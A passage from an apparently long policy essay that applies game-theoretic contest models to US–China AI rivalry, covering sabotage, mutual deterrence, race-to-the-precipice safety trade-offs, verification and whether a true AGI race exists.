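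He doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, which is the premise that makes sabotage look necessary. He argues that a state would have to turn AGI into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and that sometimes this would fail. He also warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives, which is the red-line problem again.

### Official positions

American policy documents have mostly described the race as something to win. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative for the United States and its allies. That goal is hard to reconcile with MAIM, under which each side accepts that it will not win outright.

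China published its own formal statement on AI in the same month, but its officials seem less focused on reaching a single goal first. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best system. If that is accurate, China currently has little reason to threaten sabotage, and Delaney's 70% estimate for his first claim depends on Chinese views changing as AI improves.

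Some on the American side are suspicious of joint limits. NIPP, a US defence policy institute, argues that because China is behind, its best strategy is to speed up while slowing everyone else down. An American official who believed this would see an offer of mutual restraint as an attempt to sabotage the US through a treaty.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A few weeks later, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement and described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, constrained only by money and physical limits. A channel would still be useful for deterrence by threat of sabotage, because it would let each side explain what it would attack and ask about a project before acting on a false alarm.

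## Race games with sabotage and shared catastrophe: effects on safety

If threats of sabotage fail to prevent an AI race, states could race and attack each other at the same time. Developers under attack would then have to decide how much care to take with a technology that might cause a disaster for everyone. Few game-theoretic papers model both sabotage and safety, so working out how sabotage affects safety means combining several papers that each study part of the situation.

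### Root's games between the United States and China

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games, adding one complication at a time. In the first game, each country chooses once. Both economies would grow most if the countries cooperated, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting aggressively whatever the other does.

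An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each economy grows by 10 without sabotage, and sabotage reduces the saboteur's growth by 1 and its victim's by 6. Each country values its own growth plus half its lead over the other.

| | A's growth | B's growth | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only A sabotages | 9 | 4 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
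| Both sabotage | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Sabotage reduces A's growth by 1 and improves its position relative to B by 5. A would not sabotage B if it cared only about growth, but it would if it valued a unit of relative position more than a fifth as much as a unit of growth.

Root next adds "wonder weapons", which AGI breakthroughs might make possible and which would upset the military balance. In the example, these weapons would make a lead more valuable. If a unit of lead is worth twice as much as a unit of growth, A's gain from sabotage rises from 1.5 to 9.

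Root finds that repetition makes the competition worse, although repeating a game usually helps cooperation because each side can punish earlier sabotage. This may be because the race could end soon. Suppose both countries hold back until one sabotages, and then sabotage each other in every later round. Mutual restraint can last if the chance of another round is at least 18% when a unit of lead is worth half a unit of growth, or at least 56% when it is worth two units. Two governments that both expected AGI within a round or two would not meet the 56% threshold.

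Pre-emptive strikes add to the instability because a country that can destroy its rival's ability to retaliate doesn't have to fear punishment, however many rounds remain.

Root's last model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous technology, and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A 2% annual risk adds up to about one in three over 20 years. Root finds that such risks could create the conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation, but this works only if a country's restraint reduces the risk, and in some races it doesn't.

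### Why a shared disaster may not slow anyone down

Suppose a state gains V if it wins the race safely and loses L if its rival does. Whoever wins, there is a chance r that the winning system causes a disaster, which costs every state D. The state's expected payoffs are

winning: (1 − r) × V − r × D

losing: −(1 − r) × L − r × D

The difference between them is the state's stake in winning:

(1 − r) × (V + L)

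The harm from the disaster drops out because the state bears it whoever wins. The table uses V and L of 100 and a 20% chance of disaster.

| Cost of the disaster | Payoff from winning | Payoff from losing | Stake in winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | −80 | 160 |
| 1,000 | −120 | −280 | 160 |
| 10,000 | −1,920 | −2,080 | 160 |

An act of sabotage that raises the state's chance of winning by 10 percentage points is worth 16 in every row. But raising the chance of disaster to 50% cuts the stake to 100.

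Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the same result in a model of two players who can each deploy AGI first. Suppose that deploying costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player 400. If the winner takes the whole prize, a player would rather deploy first than be beaten once the prize exceeds 12.5, but would rather deploy than have nobody deploy only if the prize exceeds 112.5.

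Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because both players rush to deploy even though they expect a loss. With a prize of 100, going first is worth −10 and coming second is worth −80. If the disaster would cost 800 instead of 400, the top of the range rises to 212.5 and the bottom doesn't change. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alarms everyone, would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs. He suggests requiring developers to post a bond that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. In the example, the bond would have to be 800, eight times the prize, to make a developer as cautious as a planner who cared about both players. He accepts that nobody could post enough to cover a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller bonds would help.

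The winner could also share the prize, and here the loser would need 47% of it. A 53–47 split gives rivals little reason to race or to sabotage each other, much as a narrow pay gap does in a firm. Between states, however, someone would have to force the winner to share.

The harm from a shared disaster does not affect a competitor's decision to deploy if its rival would deploy anyway with the same risk. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study the choice countries face before a race is under way. In their model, exactly one of two countries will build AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Each country's choice affects how dangerous the system is, so the harm does affect its decision. They find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs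 of AGI exceed the advantage of being first.

Tan answers that he models a race already in progress, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The disagreement is therefore about whether a rival would slow down too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think it might. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

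### When sabotage can prevent the disaster

Sabotage that stops everyone from finishing can make the cost of the disaster matter to the decision again. Tan draws a similar contrast between nuclear weapons and his AI race. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike. In the AI race, waiting offers no protection because the rival goes ahead.

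Suppose two equally matched states are in a race with V and L at 100 and a 20% chance of a disaster in which each loses 1,000. Each state expects to lose 200 from the race, so an attack with a 10% chance of permanently ending both projects is worth 20 to the attacker. If each state would lose 10,000 in the disaster, the same attack is worth 200. A worse disaster gives each state more reason to end the race but no more reason to win it.

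The attacker gains this protection only if it also stops its own project. If it destroys only its rival's project, it wins the race, but the 20% chance of disaster remains. A state without a serious AI project has less to give up. In the example, it expects to lose 280 whoever wins the race, so ending the race is worth 280 to it.

The cost of disaster also matters when a state thinks its rival is more careless. Tan calls the extra benefit of acting first the "saviour premium". Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With a disaster cost of 400, the premium is 10% of 400, or 40. If the rival would otherwise deploy, that is enough to make the state deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The premium would also make it more willing to sabotage the rival. Both sides can believe they are the more careful one, although at most one can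 be right. Tan writes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified moving fast in this way.

### Spending a lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers can trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

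In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter e, called enmity, measures how much a team dislikes seeing a rival succeed. At e = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety level s. To win, the runner-up has to cut its safety level to just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile if

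s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without provoking the runner-up to overtake it.

| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |

Armstrong and colleagues do not include sabotage, but its effect can be inferred from their model. At an enmity of 1, an attack that cuts the leader's lead from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%. An attack would probably also increase enmity. If it cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 and raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 80%.

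By the same reasoning, a leader that sabotages the runner-up can make the race safer, because widening its lead from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the chance of disaster. But when there are several competitors, the leader is usually the main target. The danger is greatest when the sides are level, and an attack that turned a lead of 0.6 into a 0.6 lead for the other side would leave the risk unchanged.

The leader in this model uses its whole lead for safety, because winning by a wide margin brings no extra benefit. A real company might use some of it to release more products. If it used only a quarter of its lead for safety, sabotage that cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.2 would raise the chance of disaster from 85% to 95%. Sabotage would then do much less harm than in the model, but only because the race was already so dangerous.

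### Threats that slow both sides

Attacking the leader narrows its lead, whereas the threat of attack could slow everyone. Barnett and Scher describe a "Threat of Sabotage" regime in which states keep AI capabilities low by threatening one another's projects. Countries might then police their own developers to avoid provoking an attack. Each side must be able to monitor and sabotage the other's projects, and Barnett and Scher note that states could improve both abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on much the same mechanism in MAIM, which works only if racing isn't worthwhile, the threat is credible and restraint is safe.

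In Armstrong and colleagues' model, slowing both sides by the same amount leaves the lead and the leader's safety level unchanged. Slowing both by the same percentage is worse because it shrinks the lead. If capabilities of 1.2 and 0.6 both fall by half, the lead drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and at an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%.

The case for threats therefore rests on the extra time they provide, which that model leaves out. Tan assumes that after t years of safety research, the chance that AGI is safe is

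1 − e^(−λt)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5, three years of research give a 78% chance of safety, and another six months raise it to 83%. If each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the extra six months reduce each side's expected loss from disaster by about 49.

Researchers disagree about how much the extra time would improve safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the argument that safety researchers need advanced AI systems, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing AI development also slows safety research. If that research ran at half speed during the six-month delay, the chance of safety would reach only 80%, and the delay would help about half as much.

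### When pausing is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability but brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins, while pausing makes its system completely safe. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C in a catastrophe.

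The next table shows how large C must be when the two states are equally capable, calculated from the formulas. The race is less predictable when a given difference in capability has less effect on each state's chance of winning.

| | Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses | Pausing is the best reply even to a rival that races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
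| Winner takes all, less predictable race | At least 0.8 | At least 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | At least 0.8 | At least 5.9 |

Below the lower figure, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above the higher figure, both pause (Safe Harmony). Between the two, each state prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do (Trust). When the states are unequal, the leader can also pause while the laggard races to catch up (Subversion).

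This model also omits sabotage, but changing the size of the lead shows what sabotage might do. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, the winner takes all and C is 1.5. The leader then pauses while the laggard races, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, since the laggard wins 38% of the time. If sabotage removes the lead, both states race and the chance rises to 15%. This agrees with the inference from Armstrong and colleagues' model.

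With a C of 3, the result is less clear because removing the lead moves the states from Subversion to Trust, where they might both race or both pause. Two equal rivals that greatly fear a catastrophe may agree on a pause more easily than a leader and a laggard would.

Tan finds that a worse catastrophe does not restrain anyone, while Roussel and colleagues find that it can. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether one side can lower the risk by holding back alone. In Tan's model, a player that waits has no effect on the risk when its rival deploys. In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, a state that pauses might still win, and would then win safely, so pausing lowers the risk even when the other side races.

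That assumption may also make a moratorium look more attractive than it is. Two states that pause in the model still produce a winner, so the "moratorium" is really a slower race with no risk. A ban that left both sides without superintelligence would deprive each of its chance at the prize. The 15% risk is also a rough estimate, which Roussel and colleagues base on expert surveys, including one in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their paper has not been peer reviewed.

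They argue that the perceived cost of losing control of AI is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and government action. Concern among researchers and the public is well documented. But most of the government action they list dates from 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of their main examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety. The government action is therefore weaker evidence that governments now fear a catastrophe more than losing the race.

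### Security, secrecy and outside checks

A developer that fears sabotage may have to choose between protecting its project and making its AI safe. Suppose the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model is ahead by 0.6 and enmity is 1. Hardening its project would reduce its lead by 0.1 but block an attack that would reduce it by 0.4. With hardening, the leader has 0.5 left to use for safety, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Without hardening, the chance is 40% if nobody attacks and 80% if somebody does. Hardening therefore makes the race safer only if an attack is more than 25% likely.

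How much security displaces safety depends on which resources it uses. Guards and interceptors need money, which the largest developers can raise, but few of the people who might work on safety. Isolating computers from the internet or restricting access to code slows everyone, including safety researchers. Some measures serve both purposes, such as controls that stop a spy from tampering with a training run and also catch unauthorised changes by staff. Preventing theft also preserves a lead that the developer could use to work on safety. There is therefore a safety argument, as well as a military one, for Frelinger and Mueller's proposal to make the AI industry more resilient.

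In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model two states that first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then repeatedly choose whether to comply with mutual restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. They find that a state cannot prove to a rival that it is complying if it cannot see what its own companies are doing. They recommend registries of computing power, licences, facility audits and incident reports.

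The same records would help a saboteur choose targets. Sytsma and Moon conclude that the state that loses more from transparency determines whether mutual restraint is feasible. A threat of sabotage gives states more to lose from transparency, so it could make the inspections that MAIM's supporters want harder to obtain. Sytsma and Moon suggest technical checks that prove compliance without revealing sensitive information. These would help if they worked well enough for rivals to trust them.

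They also find that fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but not cheating meant purely to reach AGI first, which only detection can deter. Detection deters less as AGI approaches, because there is less time to punish cheaters. Tan sees a similar danger in good monitoring. It reassures a state whose rival is years behind, but a state that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. That state might prefer to sabotage its rival if it could.

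Armstrong and colleagues find that secrecy can make a race safer. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team takes more risks when it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close behind. Secrecy could therefore reduce risk, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can also prevent the trust needed for agreements. As a compromise, outsiders could verify a developer's precautions without publishing how advanced its systems are, because in the model the harm comes from information about capability. Inspectors would find it hard, though, to judge precautions without learning something about the system.

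Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already sabotaged its systems. Both sides might then expect to win.

### Evidence from outside the models

No AI race has yet shown how large-scale sabotage affects safety. The nearest thing to a direct test is Breakwater, a game RAND researchers developed to study when rivals in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other, and how beliefs about the speed of progress affect that choice. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents observations and hypotheses from the first few plays. Playing the game can reveal considerations that equations leave out, but players do not face the consequences that national leaders would.

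There is some evidence that safety work suffers under commercial competition. Tan cites OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable AI, after both of its leaders resigned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite a report that the company never gave the team the 20% of computing power it had promised. Both events fit the claim that developers cut safety work to move faster. Neither involved sabotage, and a dispute over how to run the company could also explain the resignations.

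Tan also thinks his model fits the acceleration of American and Chinese AI development in 2024 and 2025, even as experts warned of extinction. This is weak evidence for the model, because leaders who thought the warnings were exaggerated would have behaved the same way.

There is better evidence on how attacks affect outside checks, though it comes from nuclear programmes. After air strikes, Iraq moved its weapons work to secret sites and Iran curtailed inspections. Both governments had other reasons to hide their work, but the attacks gave them a strong new one. An AI developer whose data centre had been bombed would have a similar reason to keep inspectors away from its next data centre.

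## What the cases share, and whether contest models fit AI rivalry

The nine cases rest on different kinds of evidence. Experiments and sports records support much of the work on promotions, lobbying and tournaments. Supplier disputes, Stuxnet, the strikes on nuclear programmes and the Gulf attacks happened, while MAIM and the race games are still arguments about the future.

| Case | Rivals | Prize | Target | Is the attack visible? | Defence | Recovery | Outcome |
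|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office promotions | A few colleagues | A raise | Often the ablest colleague | Rarely | Supervision, smaller pay gaps | Not modelled | More sabotage where pay gaps are larger |
| Lobbying | Two or more | A licence or favour | A rival's case | Sometimes | More bidders | Not modelled | Less output, sometimes more spending |
| Sport | Two in a match, more in a race | Points, titles | The only opponent, or the strongest | Yes | Referees, penalties | The victim usually plays on | More fouls when stakes rise |
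| Supplier cut-offs and chip controls | Several companies, or two states | Sales, a technological lead | Models, chips | Yes | Other suppliers, home-made substitutes | Weeks for models, years for chips | Higher costs, but rivals stay in |
| Stuxnet | One programme, probably two attackers | Delay to a bomb | Centrifuges | Hidden for about a year | Detection, attribution | Probably months | Enrichment continued |
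| Strikes on nuclear programmes | One programme, one or two attackers | Delay to a bomb | Reactors, enrichment plants | Yes | Burial, dispersal, secrecy | Months to never | Disputed delays, fewer inspections |
| Gulf data centres | Two sides in a war | Military advantage | Amazon's buildings | Yes | Backups, dispersal, interceptors | Over six months for buildings | AI construction mostly continued |
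| MAIM | Two or more states | Superintelligence | AI projects | The threat has to be | Hardening | Depends on the target | Untested |
| Race games | Usually two | Being first | The leader's lead | Usually assumed | Hardening | Mostly not modelled | A narrower lead often means less safety |

### What recurs and what depends on the setting

Higher stakes lead to more sabotage in most theoretical models, in laboratory tournaments and in Spanish football. The conflicts between states are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because nobody can observe the same two governments competing for a smaller prize.

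Sabotage also delays rivals far more often than it removes them. Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet, DeepSeek built good models with restricted chips, and most of Amazon's customers restarted elsewhere. Only Syria's nuclear programme seems to have ended, and the civil war may explain much of that. Some of the MAIM calculations assume that a successful attack ends a project, which makes the threat look stronger than these cases suggest.

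In almost every real case, people disagree about the motive. The ByteDance intern, Anthropic, OpenAI, the American officials who restricted chips and the Iranian forces that hit Amazon may each have had a reason other than getting ahead of a competitor. Contest models assume the motive, so they can't be used to settle these disputes. But the motive determines what would make a saboteur stop, which could be better safeguards in one case and a smaller prize in another.

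Several other results change with the rules of the contest.

| Feature | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | A fixed amount: the leader gains most from attacking | A percentage: both sides of a duel gain equally |
| Number of rivals | Two: the saboteur keeps the whole gain | Several: bystanders share it |
| How the winner is chosen | By share of output: every rival is an equally good target | By highest output: the strongest rival is the best target |
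| Rounds | One: a lead always helps | Several: a small visible lead can be worse than none |
| Prizes | One: rivals attack the strongest | Several: they may attack the weakest |

Sabotage can do both fixed and proportional damage to AI projects. A missile destroys a fixed amount of equipment, while a flaw in training software spoils a percentage of everything the victim runs. The number of rivals depends on whether one counts companies or states.

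### Companies under one law, states under none

The usual remedies for sabotage need an organiser who can punish offenders. Courts play this role for companies, which makes lawful methods such as refusing supply more attractive to them. Courts can't punish the United States or China, so the two countries have to rely more on deterrence and quick recovery. When a company in one country attacks a company in the other, courts may be unable to punish it, because the attacker's government may decline to prosecute or may even have ordered the attack.

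In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a partial substitute for an organiser. Leading states and companies would form a cartel that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because membership could bring government contracts and protect their access to markets. The cartel could therefore punish a company by excluding it, but it would have much less power over a large state that secretly attacked another.

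The two contests also affect each other. American chip controls raise costs for Chinese companies, and Iran attacked Amazon because of its work for the American military. A company that is safe from its competitors may therefore still need protection from a foreign state.

### A fixed and known prize

The simplest contest models assume that everybody knows what the prize is worth, but estimates of the value of leading in AI differ enormously. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls the winner's advantage close to infinite and defeat fatal. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that even a state with a huge AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

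Suppose superintelligence might bring a country dominance worth 400. A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that winning the race would bring this, and B thinks the chance is one in 16. A therefore values winning at 100 and B at 25. If both know these valuations, A's chance of winning the share contest is 100/(100 + 25), or 80%. Each side spends its valuation multiplied by both sides' chances of winning, which gives 16 for A and 4 for B.

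| | A spends | B spends | A's net gain | B's net gain | Value to A of halving B's output | Value to B of halving A's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both value winning at 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| A values it at 100, B at 25 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 1 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| As above, but B thinks losing would cost it 75 | 25 | 25 | 25 | −50 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The last two columns assume that spending does not change after the attack. In this contest, disagreement about the prize cuts total spending from 50 to 20, and an attack that costs 10 is no longer worthwhile for either side.

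If A wrongly thinks that B also values winning at 100, A will expect an attack costing 10 to be worthwhile, and may attack a rival that is barely competing. B's valuation could also change quickly, for example quadrupling if a breakthrough persuaded B that the chance of dominance was one in four.

The last row shows what A loses if B becomes afraid of losing. B's stake rises to 100, because B now compares a gain of 25 with a loss of 75, and A's net gain falls from 64 to 25. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can become a self-fulfilling prophecy by convincing an opponent that it has to race too. President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is therefore risky for the leading country to make. It might encourage Americans to invest more, but in the example that benefit would have to be worth at least 39 to A to offset the effect on B.

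### A single winner

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a small lead in AI ability would let a country dominate its rivals. Dominance may require a long lead, and competitors can shorten a lead by stealing a model or training their own on its outputs. If so, a country could finish first without gaining a decisive advantage.

A trailing state then only has to keep the gap small, not overtake the leader. In the earlier example, the leader expects to be seven months ahead, with a two-thirds chance that the actual lead is within six months of that. If dominance takes a 12-month lead, the leader has about a 20% chance of getting it, and sabotage that delays the leader by 2.4 months cuts that chance to 11%. If dominance takes a two-year lead, the chance is below 1% even without sabotage, so sabotage can reduce it by less than one percentage point.

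There may also be several prizes. In their edited collection, Kreps and colleagues cite an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five separate races between the United States and China. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the competition to a pentathlon and recommends resilience and risk management. Suppose the prize of 100 is split into five equal prizes, and the sides are level in all five contests. An attack that halves the rival's output in one contest is worth 3.3, compared with 16.7 when there is a single prize. An attack that halves its output in all five, by hitting a shared input such as chips or electricity, is still worth 16.7. A competition with several prizes should therefore have fewer narrow attacks, but shared inputs remain attractive targets.

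The contest between companies already has several winners, since customers can buy from more than one developer. A company that comes second may have a profitable business and much to lose from a fight.

### Losers who are no worse off

In the simplest contest, a loser loses only what it spent. This is roughly true of a company's investors, who can't lose more than they put in. States may lose much more. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state treats being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome.

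If two equal states each gain 100 by winning and lose 100 when the other wins, each has a stake of 200, so each spends 50. On average, each loses 50 overall. Neither drops out, because it would then lose 100 for certain.

Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons implies that this fear is exaggerated for some countries. An attacker could not test a plan to destroy every enemy warhead at once, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its movements or find other ways to deliver its weapons. China and Russia are therefore better protected than countries without nuclear weapons, which may have the most to fear from a dominant AI power and the least ability to stop it.

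Fearon is more worried that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. That danger would threaten both the winner and the loser, so it may do little to reduce either side's stake in winning, like the shared disaster in the race games. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a state could attack to prevent a disarming strike that its rival could never carry out.

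### Moves at the same time

The share contest assumes that each side chooses its spending without seeing the other's, but AI developers often announce large commitments publicly. Roussel and colleagues cite Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

If two equal competitors value the prize at 100, the order in which they commit does not matter, and each still spends 25. The order does matter when A values winning at 100 and B at 25. If A commits first, it spends 25, and B's best reply is to spend nothing. A's net gain is then 75, up from 64 when they choose at the same time. If B commits first, it spends only about 1.6, and A replies with about 10.9. Both are better off than when they choose at the same time, with a net gain of about 77 for A and 1.6 for B.

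An early public commitment can therefore discourage a rival that doesn't care much about the prize, but not one that fears losing. If B's stake were 100, it would match A's 25. The example also leaves out sabotage, which gives each side a reason to act before the other has protected its project.

### Known standings

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of AI ability are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

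Suppose a confrontation would decide a prize of 100 and cost each side 8. If both know that their chances are even, each expects 42 from the confrontation, so both would do better with an equal split. If each thinks it has a 60% chance, each expects 52, and no split of 100 gives both that much. The confrontation can then happen even though at least one side is overestimating its chances.

Sarah Kreps, who also co-wrote the study of attacks on nuclear facilities, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't judge one another's progress. She argues that a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, but in the models of sabotage over several rounds, a leader has reason to hide its progress. Inspections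 might give states some of the same information about one another's progress without a faster race.

Delaney is less worried about surprise. He expects that if AI takes months or years to pull away, China will probably notice in time to respond, although a sudden improvement in algorithms could surprise it. The time to respond would also allow time for sabotage.

### A finish line

A contest model usually ends when somebody wins the prize, but there is no agreed finish in AI. The collection by Kreps and colleagues contains different definitions of AGI and of the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the first AGI might be safe and a later system disastrous, so the winner would still have to be careful after winning.

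The expected finish date affects whether sabotage is worthwhile. Suppose an attack halves a rival's output for one year, after which the rival fully recovers. If the sides are level and the prize is 100, the attack is worth 16.7 if the race ends that year and nothing if it doesn't. An attack that costs 5 is worthwhile only if the chance of the race ending that year is above 30%.

In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Spread evenly over the years to 2047, that is about 2% a year, which makes the attack worth only about 0.3. Many people now expect AGI much sooner. A government that expects the race to end within a year or two has far more reason to attack, even if it values the prize the same as before.

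Without a finish, rivals could also keep punishing sabotage, which would make mutual restraint easier to sustain.

### Whether there is a race at all

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI as acting mainly to reach it before anyone else. They argue that a race needs a goal that settles the competition. Without one, they compare AI development to economic growth, which nobody describes as a race in this sense.

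In 2025 they saw little sign of a race between countries. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published the weights of many leading models. They also cite *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He concluded that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment showed that China was racing to develop AGI. He also thinks that talk of a race is itself harmful, because it creates mistrust that hinders cooperation.

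Some of this evidence has other explanations. A trailing company might give its model away to take customers from the leader, which makes sense in a commercial race. Wu's roadmap shows that at least one large Chinese company is aiming at superintelligence, although a company's plan is not a national plan.

The evidence is also weaker for the United States than for China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a racing country would try to slow its competitors as well as speed up its own progress. The United States uses chip controls to slow its competitors, and its AI Action Plan says the country must win. Rendall and colleagues still thought in October 2026 that China did not appear intent on racing to superintelligence. The United States may therefore be racing a country that is mostly competing in a different way, much like A in the example above.

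Contest theory can apply without a race to AGI. Two companies that spend heavily to win the same customers are in a contest even if neither can win permanently. If the critics are right, the prize spread is smaller and the models predict less sabotage, especially by states.

### Whether it is a trust dilemma

A racing country and a cautious one could still reach an agreement. If their rivalry is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria.

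Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the pro-racing payoffs shown earlier and change one thing at a time. The first four rows below show their steps, and the last row shows the payoffs Katzke and Futerman use. In every row, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, shows how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before the state holds back too.

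| Assumption | Both hold back | Lone racer | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing brings dominance | 3 | 4 | 2 | No level is enough |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | No level is enough |
| Dominance is also doubtful | 3 | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| Cooperation also brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman's payoffs | 10 | 2 | 1 | 11% |

Katzke and Futerman base their payoffs on three dangers of a race: great-power war, losing control of the AI, and a concentration of power that could end democracy in the winning country. They argue that superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control. States would therefore accept imperfect checks on one another. The threat of sabotage supports this argument because it makes racing alone less attractive.

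Another example in their paper requires much more trust. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. On these numbers, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

The example leaves out the risk of war. If building also brought a 15% chance of a war that the United States considered equally bad, its total risk would be about 23%, and it would hold back. So whether weak checks are enough depends heavily on how likely other states are to attack a project. Katzke and Futerman argue convincingly that this risk deserves attention, but they have no good way to measure it.

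Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking compliance, because a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. States could keep these separate from military computers, so that inspections would expose fewer secrets. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about controlling AI in general, since civilian and military systems are often identical. Katzke and Futerman agree but think superintelligence is an exception. They concede that their case would weaken if developers learned to train such systems across many smaller sites or with far less computing power.

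The three dangers also affect a country and its leaders differently. Concentrated power harms a democracy, but a leader who expected to hold that power might see it as a reason to race. The trust dilemma assumes that governments act for the survival and security of the whole state.

### What simple models are good for

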